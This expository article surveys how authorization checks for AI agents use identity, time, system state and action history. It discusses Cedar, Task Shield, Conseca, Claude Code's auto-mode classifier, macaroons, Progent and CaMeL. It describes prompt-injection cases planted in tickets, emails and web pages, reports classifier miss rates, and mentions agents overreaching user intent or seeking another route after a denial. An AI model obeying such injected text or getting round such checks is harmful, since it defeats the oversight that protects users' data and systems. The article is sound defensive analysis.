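# Runtime context in authorization decisions for AI agents: identity, time, system state and action history

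## What an authorization decision is, and what a conversation leaves out

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works towards a goal by calling tools. It queries a database, sends a message or changes a file, then reads the result and picks its next step. A tool call is a structured request to run an operation outside the model, and some of these operations do irreversible damage. Organisations that run agents therefore put a check between the model and the tools. For each call, the check makes what security engineers call an authorization decision, which is whether this actor may perform this action on this resource now.

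The problem is much older than language models, and most of the vocabulary comes from the decades when people first had to share computers. With agents, the dispute is over what the decision should be based on. An agent works from a conversation, meaning all the text the model is given: standing instructions, the user's messages and tool results. The runtime context consists of facts about the moment of the request that lie outside that text, such as who is really asking, the time, the state of the affected systems and what the agent has already done.

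### Knowing who someone is, and deciding what they may do

*Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes authorization from authentication. Authentication checks that a trusted organisation gave the requester the identifier they present. Authorization then permits or denies access. When a badge reader recognises an employee, it has authenticated her, but the system must still decide whether she may enter the server room.

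The actor in such a decision is the principal. Hu and colleagues allow the principal to be an autonomous service or application, but add that a computer must always act on behalf of a person or organisation with the authority to do what it does. So with an agent there are normally two parties to keep track of, the agent and the person or organisation it acts for.

Two design principles from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, still frame the discussion. Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs, which limits the damage from an accident or error. Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder pictured a wall around each protected object, with a door in it and a guard at the door. The guard needs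 a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and the rule applies during recovery and maintenance as well as normal running. Designers should also be suspicious of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted refusal to be the default. A mistake in a mechanism that grants access tends to refuse someone, who soon complains, whereas a mistake in one that lists what to exclude tends to let someone in unnoticed. They also described a time-based restriction, in which a user wants a file to be available only on weekdays between nine and four. The standard sharing controls of that era could not express this, so the user would have had to program it himself.

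### What changes when the program is an agent

In a conventional program, a developer has written down beforehand which operation can follow which, so a security team can read the code, list the operations and grant those. An agent chooses its sequence of steps while it runs. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records. The assistant can process the records on the company's own machines or send them to a hosted analysis service. Both routes produce the report, but the hosted one discloses the records to another organisation, which the user who asked for the report may never have considered. The smallest set of privileges the job needs therefore depends on which plan the agent picks. Complete mediation also gets harder, because one step by the agent can set off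 effects in several tools, in other agents and in outside services.

The other difference is that conventional software keeps its control logic separate from the data it handles, while an agent's next step comes out of a conversation that mixes instructions and data. In the same example from Zhou and Zhang, the user has permitted the assistant to send the finished report to the partner's contact. A trusted directory identifies the contact as Alice, but a document the assistant retrieves contains an instruction to copy in Bob as well. Both are text relevant to the task, but the directory entry only identifies the recipient the user had already permitted, while following the document's instruction would result in a disclosure that nobody permitted.

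A person would probably see the difference between commands and data, but a model may not always. In *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, AWS engineers write that language models do not robustly tell the two apart, since everything reaches them as tokens. This allows an attack called prompt injection, in which the model takes text in material the agent reads as an instruction. AWS concludes that a careful designer should treat the model as an untrusted actor and put the authorization check outside it. AWS sells a product that does this, so it has a commercial interest in the remedy, but the survey, which has no product to sell, describes the same mixing of instructions and observations.

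### The decision as a function

Stripped of machinery, an authorization decision is a function with four inputs and three possible values:

*f*(principal, action, resource, context) → allow, deny or ask

The documentation of Cedar, an open-source language for writing authorization policies, puts the four inputs to an authorization decision in one question: "Can this principal take this action on this resource in this context?" *Authorization API 1.0*, edited by Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), is an industry standard for exchanging such questions and their answers between products from different makers. It requires the principal (which it calls the subject), the action and the resource. The context is optional and may include, for example, the time of day and the location from which the request came. The standard also notes that many decision systems keep no state of their own and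 rely on the caller to send whatever attributes the policy needs. If nobody sends a fact and the system can't look it up elsewhere, the fact plays no part in the decision.

People who work on language models use "context" to mean the text given to the model. In an authorization request, "context" means a small record of values, such as a time stamp, that the software around the model fills in. Runtime context is broader than that record. It also includes identity, which enters the function as the principal, and system state, which can enter as a property of the resource.

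The third value, ask, is the least settled of the three. Cedar returns only Allow or Deny, and the standard returns only true or false, so engineers have to build "ask" on top. *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft extension to the standard, describes one way to do this. The system returns a denial marked to show that the caller may request access. The caller files a request, which an approval process handles asynchronously, and the denial stands in the meantime. The draft also provides for a second evaluation after the approval, so the approval need not determine whether the action is allowed later.

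*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes a function that takes the agent's identity, the steps it has taken so far, its proposed next action and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability that the action violates a policy. Unlike the four-part request, this function has a separate input for history. Someone still has to decide what probability is too high.

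### One tool call, from the model to the database

Suppose a company has an operations agent that looks after its databases, and an administrator types: "Delete the customer records marked inactive."

The orchestrator, the ordinary software that runs the model in a loop, gives the model the conversation and a list of tools. The model produces a call with the operation *delete_records*, the table *customers* and the condition that the status is inactive. This call is only text, and the database hasn't changed yet. AWS emphasizes that the model can act only through the orchestrator, so a check between the orchestrator and the tools can catch everything the model tries to do.

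The enforcement point sits on that path, where it intercepts each request and carries out the decision on it. In the AWS product, it is a gateway that refuses every call unless a policy allows it. The gateway also filters the tool list shown to the model, removing any operation that the current policies would always refuse.

The gateway then has to turn the call into the four-part request. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) is a draft standard for this mapping in the Model Context Protocol, a common format through which agents find and call tools. In an example from the OpenID Foundation's *Getting Cozy with COAZ*, the call is to a tool named *get_customer*. The user's login token supplies the subject, alice@example.com. The action is the tool's name, the resource is the customer number from the call's arguments, and the context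 holds an identifier for the agent and a case number. For the deletion, the same mapping makes the administrator the principal, *delete_records* the action, and the customer table the resource. The context is whatever the company has arranged for the gateway to add.

These values come from different sources. A login system issues the token, which the model cannot alter, but the model writes the arguments. AWS illustrates the difference with an online shop, where the customer's tier comes from the token and the order quantity from the model. Both kinds of value can appear in the context record. In the OpenID Foundation example, "context" contains the agent's identifier, which comes from the token, and the case number, which comes from the arguments.

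Next the gateway sends the request to the decision point, the component that evaluates the policy and returns an answer. In Cedar, each policy either permits or forbids. The answer is Allow if at least one permit policy matches the request and no forbid policy does. Otherwise it is Deny. In an example from the documentation, one policy permits Jane to do anything with a certain photo, but another forbids everyone except the owner to view photos tagged "Private". The photo has that tag and Jane is not its owner, so she cannot view it.

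Authorization systems differ in how they handle a policy that needs missing information. Cedar skips any policy whose evaluation ends in an error, because its designers did not want one faulty new policy to make a working application refuse every request. But Cedar also skips a forbidding policy that fails because a value is missing. Another policy can then permit the request, unless the application reads the error report and overrides the decision. Gazitt and colleagues instead treat an error in a single evaluation as a refusal. Refusing when necessary information is missing is called failing closed.

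If the decision is allow, the gateway passes the call to the database tool, which deletes the rows, and a confirmation is added to the conversation. If the decision is deny, the model receives a refusal and may well try another way to delete the rows, such as running a command directly on the database server. The enforcement point at the gateway achieves very little if that other route has none, so complete mediation in practice means having an enforcement point on every route to the data.

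### The same words in different circumstances

In the base case, the deletion is proper. The administrator works for the company and has the right to delete such records, and the records really are out of use. There is no freeze on changes, last night's backup succeeded, the agent has read nothing from outside the company, and it is a Tuesday afternoon with an engineer on call. Each of the five variants below changes one of these facts but not the administrator's sentence.

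| Variant | What differs | Where a record of it would be |
|---|---|---|
| Expired contract | The requester's contract ended yesterday | Staff directory |
| Change freeze | The company has suspended all changes to live systems | Change calendar |
| Failed backup | Last night's backup failed | Backup log |
| Outsider's ticket | Four steps earlier the agent read a support ticket from an outsider | The agent's event history |
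| Unattended hour | It is 02:30 and nobody is on call | Clock and on-call rota |

Once the contract has expired, the person no longer has the right to give the order, though authentication may still succeed with a login from the day before. During the freeze, the administrator's rights are intact, but the company has suspended their use. The failed backup changes nobody's permissions, but it means that a deletion staff could have reversed may now be permanent. There may also be nothing wrong with the deletion at 02:30, but a mistake could go unnoticed until morning.

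The ticket differs from the other examples because its text passed through the conversation. The administrator's words are the same as in the base case, but the full text given to the model is different. The ticket may be harmless, or it may contain a sentence that led the agent, a step or two later, to mark some accounts inactive that were still in use. The event history, the recorded sequence of the agent's requests and their outcomes, adds a record that the agent read the ticket, and this record does not depend on the model's account.

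The check should not necessarily refuse in all five variants. If the ticket was only a question about an invoice, stopping the deletion is a false denial, which means refusing an action that the rules allowed and the requester wanted.

People who build and study these checks hold five main views about what the decision should rest on. Some think the conversation is enough, because it shows what the user wants and whether the call serves it. A second group would have the designer fix the agent's authority in advance, so narrowly that little is left to decide at run time. A third wants the policy to use current facts about who is acting and for whom, what time it is, and what state the systems are in. A fourth would judge each call by what the agent has already done. A fifth would compute a risk score from how unusual the request is, and stop or escalate the outliers. They disagree about whether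 the extra facts prevent harm that the conversation and fixed permissions would let through, and about whether anyone can rely on those facts at the moment of the decision, when the record behind them may be wrong, out of date or forged.

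## Judging an action from the conversation

Whether an agent should delete an email depends largely on why the user wants it deleted. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, use this example to argue that nobody can judge an action apart from its purpose, since the same operation can clear out the trash or erase sensitive messages. They say hand-written rules and permission pop-ups worked well enough for phone apps because each app did only a few things. A general-purpose assistant takes on tasks that no rule author has foreseen, but the user's request is always in the conversation.

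Fixed rules also have trouble expressing what people care about. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines the security rules that developers write in CLAUDE.md, a file of plain-language instructions for the coding agent Claude Code. By its human annotators' strict standard, built-in permission settings could enforce only 4.4% of those rules. For instance, "Never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, which no permission pattern inspects. Enforcing it requires reading and understanding the file, which language models are good at.

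### Checking each step against the task

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, stop asking whether an action is harmful and ask whether it serves what the user wanted. Their system, Task Shield, uses a language model to extract every instruction from each new message, including implied and nested ones. The user's instructions go into a set of tasks, *T*. The model then takes each instruction from elsewhere, such as a line in a tool result or a call the agent plans to make, and scores from 0 to 1 how much it contributes to each task in the set. An instruction *e* fails only if its scores add up to nothing:

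Σ ContributesTo(*e*, *t*) = 0, summed over every *t* in *T*

Task Shield blocks a tool call that fails its check. It also sends the agent a warning that identifies the stray instruction and repeats the user's goals, so that the agent can try another action.

Judging an action from the conversation is more flexible than telling the agent to ignore all instructions in tool results. A user who says "Complete my to-do list tasks" wants the agent to follow instructions from a document. If the list includes an electricity bill, paying it is part of what the user asked for.

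Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated travel, office, banking and Slack tasks with planted malicious instructions. The most effective of three attacks succeeded 47.69% of the time against an undefended GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and 2.07% of the time with Task Shield. Under that attack, the agent also completed more of its users' tasks, 69.79% with Task Shield compared with 50.08% without it. Task completion barely changed under the two weaker attacks. They ran each task only once.

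However, an action can contribute to a task without being authorized. Zhou and Zhang describe Task Shield as a test of relevance, which is different from a grant of authority. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells a cooking assistant to order ingredients, and the recipe page contains the text "use payment method ending in 9876." Choosing a card helps complete the purchase, but the website has no right to choose it.

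### Writing a policy for a single task

Tsai and Bagdasarian propose Conseca, a system that sets a new policy for what the agent may do each time the user gives it a task. A separate model writes the policy in a form that a person can check, and ordinary code then compares every action the agent proposes with the policy. The policy model receives only trusted context, such as data the user provided, so a malicious email may still mislead the agent but can't loosen the policy.

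Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that a model with the full context could best define which actions are appropriate, and that they give up some of that accuracy for security. The to-do list is a hard case for this design because the policy is written before anyone opens the list to see which errands are on it.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises two further problems. An agent under an attacker's control could work out what the policy probably permits, then chain together actions that each look harmless. The design also assumes that the model writing the policy is safe.

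### The permission classifier in Claude Code

Anthropic's Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. By default, it used to ask the user before doing either, and users accepted 93% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In auto mode, a language model makes most of these decisions instead, acting as a classifier that determines whether to block an action.

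Many actions never reach the classifier because fixed rules allow read-only tools and file edits inside the project, which the developer can review later. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose because it could lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes tool results, because injected instructions usually arrive in them.

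The classifier works in two stages. A fast stage, instructed to lean towards blocking, gives only a yes or no. If the answer is to block, a slower stage reasons through the same material and may overrule it. Under the standing instructions, anything the agent chose on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" therefore doesn't authorize deleting a whole batch of them. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and turns to a human.

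Anthropic measured false denials on its own employees' traffic. It measured misses on 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | False denials, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 real overreaches | Misses, 1,000 synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removes nearly all the false denials but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is only about nine actions, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared code repository.

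One of Anthropic's experiments supports the view that the user's words matter. When the classifier received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

The classifier also caught far more dangerous commands than people reviewing approval prompts. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among their routine approvals. They stopped it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. However, the testers had none of their own work at stake, and the danger was visible in the text of the command, which suits a classifier that works from text.

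Vague requests are harder to judge. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test by Ji and colleagues that left the target or scope of 128 requests ambiguous to varying degrees. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far. Fixed rules let some of these actions bypass the classifier, but it still missed 70.3% of those that reached it. These figures are second-hand, and the test deliberately used difficult cases. Still, unclear requests are a serious problem if authorization depends on whether the user asked for the action.

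### When two situations share a conversation

Even if every user spoke clearly and every model understood perfectly, a check based only on the conversation and the proposed call could still be wrong. Let *c* be the conversation, *a* the proposed call and *r* the runtime context. Suppose the right answer is allow when the context is *r*₁ and deny when it is *r*₂, with *c* and *a* the same in both cases. A check that computes some function *g*(*c*, *a*) gives the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

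Randomising doesn't help, because a check that allows the call with probability *p* errs with probability *p* in *r*₂ and 1 − *p* in *r*₁, so the error rates always add up to 1. A smarter model doesn't help either, because the argument holds however *g* works.

Siu and colleagues offer a way to state what is missing. They define the execution context of an agent at step *t* as

*C*ₜ = (*p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ, *E*ₜ, *S*auth,ₜ, *G*)

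Here *p* is the user's prompt, *Tr* the trajectory of actions and results so far, and *M* the agent's memory. The model works from these three. *E* is the state of the outside systems, *S*auth the set of currently authenticated sources, and *G* a graph of which sources may access or influence which others. The conversation need not contain *E*, *S*auth or *G*, and two runs with the same content can produce the same action even when one of these differs.

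An action is secure, on their definition, if it passes four tests:

- **Task alignment:** the user's objective is permissible, and the agent's steps so far still serve it.
- **Action alignment:** this particular action serves the objective.
- **Source authorization:** the instructions behind the action came from authenticated sources, or the action serves the objective anyway.
- **Data isolation:** information flows only where the graph permits.

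The tests rely on idealised functions, such as one that identifies exactly which text caused an action. Siu and colleagues present these as a specification that real systems can only approximate.

Applying the framework to the five variants of the record-deletion request gives a mixed result:

| Variant | Part of the context that changes | Same conversation? | Do the tests catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
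| Expired contract | Permission graph, once somebody updates it | Yes | Yes, through data isolation |
| Change freeze | State of outside systems | Yes | Only if the company also edits the graph |
| Failed backup | State of outside systems | Yes | No |
| Outsider's ticket | Trajectory | No | Only by tracing the deletion back to the ticket |
| Unattended hour | State of outside systems | Yes | No |

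Siu and colleagues' definition of context is more useful here than their definition of security. The gap in the last column arises because the execution context includes *E*, but none of the four tests in the formula uses it as an input. A change freeze therefore has no effect unless somebody translates it into permissions or the agent happens to have looked it up. The source test also never blocks anything by itself, because it accepts an instruction from anyone as long as the action serves the objective, which action alignment already requires. Read literally, the formula would allow text on the recipe page to determine which payment card is used unless data isolation prevented it, although Siu and colleagues call that case a violation.

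The identical-conversations argument doesn't settle all five variants either. It works only if identical conversations call for different decisions, which is clear for the expired contract and the freeze. With the failed backup or the unattended hour, a company might reasonably accept the risk and let the deletion proceed. The argument doesn't apply to the ticket, because its text is in the conversation. But Conseca and Anthropic's classifier would both leave out this evidence to guard against attackers. Conseca's policy model would not receive an untrusted ticket, and Anthropic's classifier would receive the call that opened the ticket but not its contents.

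Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the argument in *Shall We Approve?* with matched pairs of coding tasks. In each of 102 tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a harmless version with the same request and command, and only the code inside the tool differs. For example, *make clean* can remove temporary build files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that isn't visible in the command.

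| What the approving model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Seeing more of the conversation made the approver more cautious, but no better at allowing the harmless twins. Asking the model to predict the effects from the command and the files the command refers to didn't fix this. Wu and colleagues ran each command in an isolated copy of the project and gave the approver a short report of the observed effects. Auto mode, with another company's model in place of Anthropic's classifier, allowed harm in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 3.9% of the harmless twins.

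These pairs show what happens when identical text calls for different answers, but not how often that happens in ordinary work. Wu and colleagues also used SABER, an existing benchmark of 682 coding tasks that can cause harm if the agent carries them out naively. Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks without an approval step, 14.8% to 18.8% with five text-based systems, and 6.7% with the effects report. These aren't everyday rates either, because SABER is designed to test dangerous situations.

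### Putting the missing facts into the prompt

The argument doesn't apply if the missing fact is written into the prompt. Adding "change freeze in force until Friday", for example, means the two conversations are no longer identical. The experiment by Wu and colleagues partly supports this approach, because the model made good use of an effects report given as text in its prompt.

After the safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, Anthropic also strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context about the environment, including whether a code repository is public and what state it is in. Anthropic reports that the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. An upload that is routine when it goes to a team's private repository can be a leak when it goes to a public one. The classifier now also receives the repository's current status before a command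 that could discard unsaved work. The user's messages may not mention any of this system state.

*A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding identity and history to the decision. In its example, Alice, a senior manager, and Bob, a junior analyst, make the same request for a summary of a financial report. A reasoning engine considers each person's identity, relationship with the agent, setting, purpose and past interactions. Alice gets the detailed figures, while Bob gets an overview without client names. The paper argues for keeping the engine separate from the agent's main model, which is open to prompt injection, and for combining a neural network with formal rules. It is a position paper and reports no experiments.

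Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, instead train the model to do the reasoning. They put permission labels for the user and the tools in the system prompt, and attach labels to any retrieved documents. Before it answers, the model must write out which resources the request needs, what the user's labels are, and whether to proceed. The rule it learns is

allow if *C*required ⊆ *C*user

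so the user must hold every label that the request requires. The training examples include users with all the necessary labels, users with the wrong ones, and members of the public with none.

The tests used three small models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On authorized tool-calling tasks, accuracy was between 94.5% and 96.1%, within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it was 3 to 10 points lower. Li and colleagues report that unauthorized requests almost never succeeded. But once the labels are known, a line of ordinary code can check whether one set contains another without making occasional mistakes, so the model is useful mainly for working out which labels a free-form request requires. The labels describe only permissions, so a change freeze or a failed backup would need another entry in the prompt.

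It matters a lot who writes these facts. If they come from the user, they are only claims, and a contractor whose contract ended yesterday can type that it has been extended. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much privilege agent defences leave open, shows how much weight auto mode gives the user's text. Its main test used the system prompt to make the agent propose particular calls, and auto mode blocked some of them. When the same instruction appeared in the user's input, auto mode allowed every call. Trusting that input is reasonable if the user wrote the instruction, but dangerous if someone else can add text to it.

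The agent could look up the facts itself, but it might not check the change calendar. Even if it did, Anthropic's classifier would not see the answer, because Anthropic deliberately withholds tool results from it. It is safer for the software around the model to fetch the facts from the company's records. The decision then rests on runtime context, and the remaining disagreement is over whether a model or a fixed rule should apply that context.

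Some models apply such facts better than others. When Wu and colleagues used a weaker approver, the effects report cut the share of harmless twins it blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. Anthropic found that extra text can also make judgments worse, because its classifier did worse on overreaching actions when it also received the agent's prose and the tool results.

Some users of auto mode add stricter controls. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes how engineers at the self-driving company Nuro forbid the most dangerous commands in their settings, including recursive deletes, and let the classifier judge the rest. It also describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who turns auto mode off and checks each call by hand when he works on production infrastructure.

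## Fixing an agent's authority in advance

The main attraction of fixing an agent's authority before it starts work is that a security team can work out the worst possible outcome from the agent's rights, without predicting what the model will do. Suppose the operations agent's only right is to delete inactive rows from the customer table. A support ticket may mislead it, but it still can't email the table to a stranger or wipe the payments database. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, applied to an AI agent.

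The check also becomes simpler, because it compares each call with a grant written earlier. It doesn't need an accurate on-call rota or a model to interpret what the user meant. An attacker has fewer inputs to forge, and the check keeps working when other systems are down.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the best-known argument for this view, based on an accident with a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run the compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file called STAT in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. One user named BILL as the destination for the debugging output. The operating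 system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acts for two parties, with some authority from each, and cannot specify which authority to use for which file. An agent that reads a stranger's support ticket while holding an administrator's rights is in much the same position.

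The obvious repairs don't work well. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output to its own directory, but somebody with proper access might want it there. It could check a list of sensitive files, but the staff would have to update the list whenever they added a sensitive file. Tymshare let programs "switch hats" between their two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

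His solution is the capability, an unforgeable token that both names a resource and gives the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and whoever ran it would pass it a second capability for the file that should receive the debugging output. A user with no capability for BILL couldn't pass one, and typing the file's name wouldn't let the compiler write to it.

### Why not decide by attributes?

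*From ABAC to ZBAC* (Karp, Haury and Davis, 2009) extends the argument to services that call one another across organisations. It groups together systems that decide by a requester's identity, role or attributes. In all of these, the requester proves who or what they are, and the service that holds the resource works out what they may do. Karp and colleagues want the requester's own organisation to make that decision beforehand and issue an authorization that travels with the request, so that the service only has to verify it.

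Some of their objections are administrative. Attributes work across organisations only if everyone agrees on what they mean. When the US National Security Agency sought agreement within the Department of Defense, the participants settled on 13 attributes, mostly identity details such as names and email addresses. Delegation is awkward too. Someone who wants a colleague to watch one shared document has to ask the document's owner to add an account, and may find it easier to share their own password. That gives the colleague all of that person's permissions and keeps the colleague's name out of the audit log.

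Karp and colleagues' main objection to identity-based authorization applies even inside one company. An identity-based system allows a request if any of the requester's permissions fits it, which they call ambient authority. For example, a user who swaps the two file names in a copy command overwrites the file she meant to copy, because she is allowed to write to both. With capabilities, she could give the command only read access to the source file, and the mistaken copy would fail.

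The problem gets worse when services call other services, as agents do. In one of their examples, a user asks a backup service to save data, and the backup service relies on a copy service run by somebody else. If the copy service acts on its own permissions, the user can ask it to copy data that it may read but she may not. If it acts on the permissions of the user and the backup service, it can do anything that either of them could do. With capabilities, it receives the right to read that one source and write to that one destination.

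Karp and colleagues concede that attributes make it easy to account for circumstances, such as day or night and war or peace, and they also let the service refuse a valid authorization that breaks the service's own policy. Their argument concerns where an agent's authority should come from, and it gives no reason to ignore a change freeze.

### A token that its holder can only narrow

A macaroon is a token that its holder can restrict further but never widen. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, who introduced the design in *Macaroons* (2014), call each restriction a caveat, meaning a condition that must be true when somebody uses the token. For the record deletion, a macaroon might look like this:

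| Part | Content | Code after this line |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | deletion-job-4471 | *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier) |
| Caveat 1 | operation = delete_records | *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, caveat 1) |
| Caveat 2 | table = customers | *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, caveat 2) |
| Caveat 3 | status = inactive | *s*₃ = HMAC(*s*₂, caveat 3) |
| Caveat 4 | time < 17:00 on Tuesday | *s*₄ = HMAC(*s*₃, caveat 4) |
| Caveat 5 | the change calendar confirms that no freeze is in force | *s*₅ = HMAC(*s*₄, caveat 5) |

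*K* is a secret key that only the database service holds. HMAC is a function that turns a key and a message into a short code. Anyone who has the key and the message can compute the code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the key. The code on each line is the key for the next, and the finished token contains only the last code, *s*₅.

To add a sixth caveat, the holder replaces *s*₅ with HMAC(*s*₅, caveat 6). Removing the fifth would require *s*₄, which the token doesn't contain. When the agent presents the token, the database service recomputes the chain from *K* and compares the result with the code it received. It then checks every caveat against the request. A call to delete from the payments table fails at caveat 2, even if the model has inferred that the user wanted it.

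The company should narrow the token's permissions before the agent gets it, because anyone who received an earlier, broader version still has it. A macaroon also works for anyone who holds it, including a thief, so Birgisson and colleagues suggest caveats that tie it to a network address or a logged-in user.

The database service can't check caveat 5 by itself. Instead of the plain sentence in the table, the caveat holds a fresh key, encrypted once for the calendar service and once for the database service. The calendar service decrypts its copy, checks for a freeze and uses the key to sign a second macaroon as confirmation. That confirmation can have its own caveats, including an expiry time minutes or seconds away. The database service decrypts the other copy of the key to verify the confirmation.

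So a macaroon only partly fixes an agent's authority in advance. Somebody writes the conditions beforehand, but whether they are met depends on the time and date when the agent uses the macaroon. Similar caveats could require confirmation from the staff directory that the administrator still works for the company, or from the backup system that last night's backup succeeded. On these points, the view that authority should be fixed in advance and the view that policies should use current facts differ mainly in whether the conditions are kept in the token or in a central policy.

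The outsider's ticket is harder to handle because the token now covers any live accounts that the agent has already marked inactive. A caveat listing the record numbers would prevent this if it were written before the agent opened the ticket.

### Rules on tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) enforces least privilege by checking an agent's tool calls before they reach the services behind the tools, so those services need no changes. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, and Progent refuses any call that no rule allows.

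In their running example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list asks the agent to summarize the user's recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so a language model proposes rules that let the agent read mail and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes a tighter rule that allows messages only to that name. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, which may fool the model into proposing a rule that allows the forwarding.

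Ordinary software checks each proposal before it takes effect. Write *A*(*P*) for the set of calls that a policy *P* allows. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the proposed policy *P*′ with the current one. The change goes through automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

so that the new policy allows nothing the old one refused. Any other change needs approval. The agent's authority can shrink on its own but can grow only with consent.

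On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence, 2.5% with the initial policy left unchanged, and 1.0% with policy updates. On ASB, a second benchmark of injection attacks, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The completion rate for users' own tasks did not fall substantially on either benchmark.

However, Shi and colleagues imitated a careless user in these tests by automatically approving every request to widen the policy. The low figures therefore reflect how well the language model wrote the rules, not the solver's guarantee. When a person reviewed the first policy and every request to widen it, the AgentDojo rate fell to zero. Only 6% of updates on that benchmark needed approval, but reviewers can be careless even when the danger is plain, as Anthropic's paid testers were.

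*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand. Shi and colleagues, who developed Progent, exclude from its scope attacks that use only the actions the task needs. For example, if the user asks the agent to buy a good laptop, text on a web page can still cause it to choose the attacker's product.

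### Tags on data

CaMeL, a system Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, records where an argument's value came from, which a rule about the value doesn't do. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, it uses two language models. One sees the user's request but none of the outside data, and writes the whole plan as a short program. The other reads outside data but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.

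Suppose a user wants to tell Bob that a meeting starts at three, and Bob's address is in a channel's messages. The program reads the messages, uses the second model to extract the address, and sends the meeting time to that address. An instruction hidden in the messages can't add a step, because the model that writes the steps never reads the messages. But the instruction may cause the second model to return the wrong address.

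CaMeL therefore tags every value. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) writes the tag as a pair of sets, one of the sources that have influenced the value and one of the parties that may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags on the arguments and can block the call if it would send private data to anyone not permitted to read it. CaMeL's designers call these tags capabilities, but they differ from Hardy's because holding a tagged value doesn't by itself give anyone the right to act.

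*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Shi and colleagues object that it requires changes inside the agent and makes the agent somewhat less useful. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises CaMeL for writing its plans in a restricted form of Python, because features such as flexible types and exceptions make it hard to prove where information can flow.

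A later system, TACIT, enforces its restrictions through a programming language's type system and keeps a single, ordinary agent loop. According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), its task scores on AgentDojo were comparable to CaMeL's, and it blocked every injection except one. In that case, the agent booked the hotel the user had asked for but quoted reviews that mentioned the attacker's hotel, which the benchmark counted as a successful attack.

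### When nobody can write the plan beforehand

These methods work best when somebody can tell at the start what the task will need. Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent may discover a resource or switch tools only after seeing intermediate results. Progent can handle a to-do list by asking for approval once the agent has read it, but CaMeL's planner never sees the list, so CaMeL has the same difficulty as Conseca.

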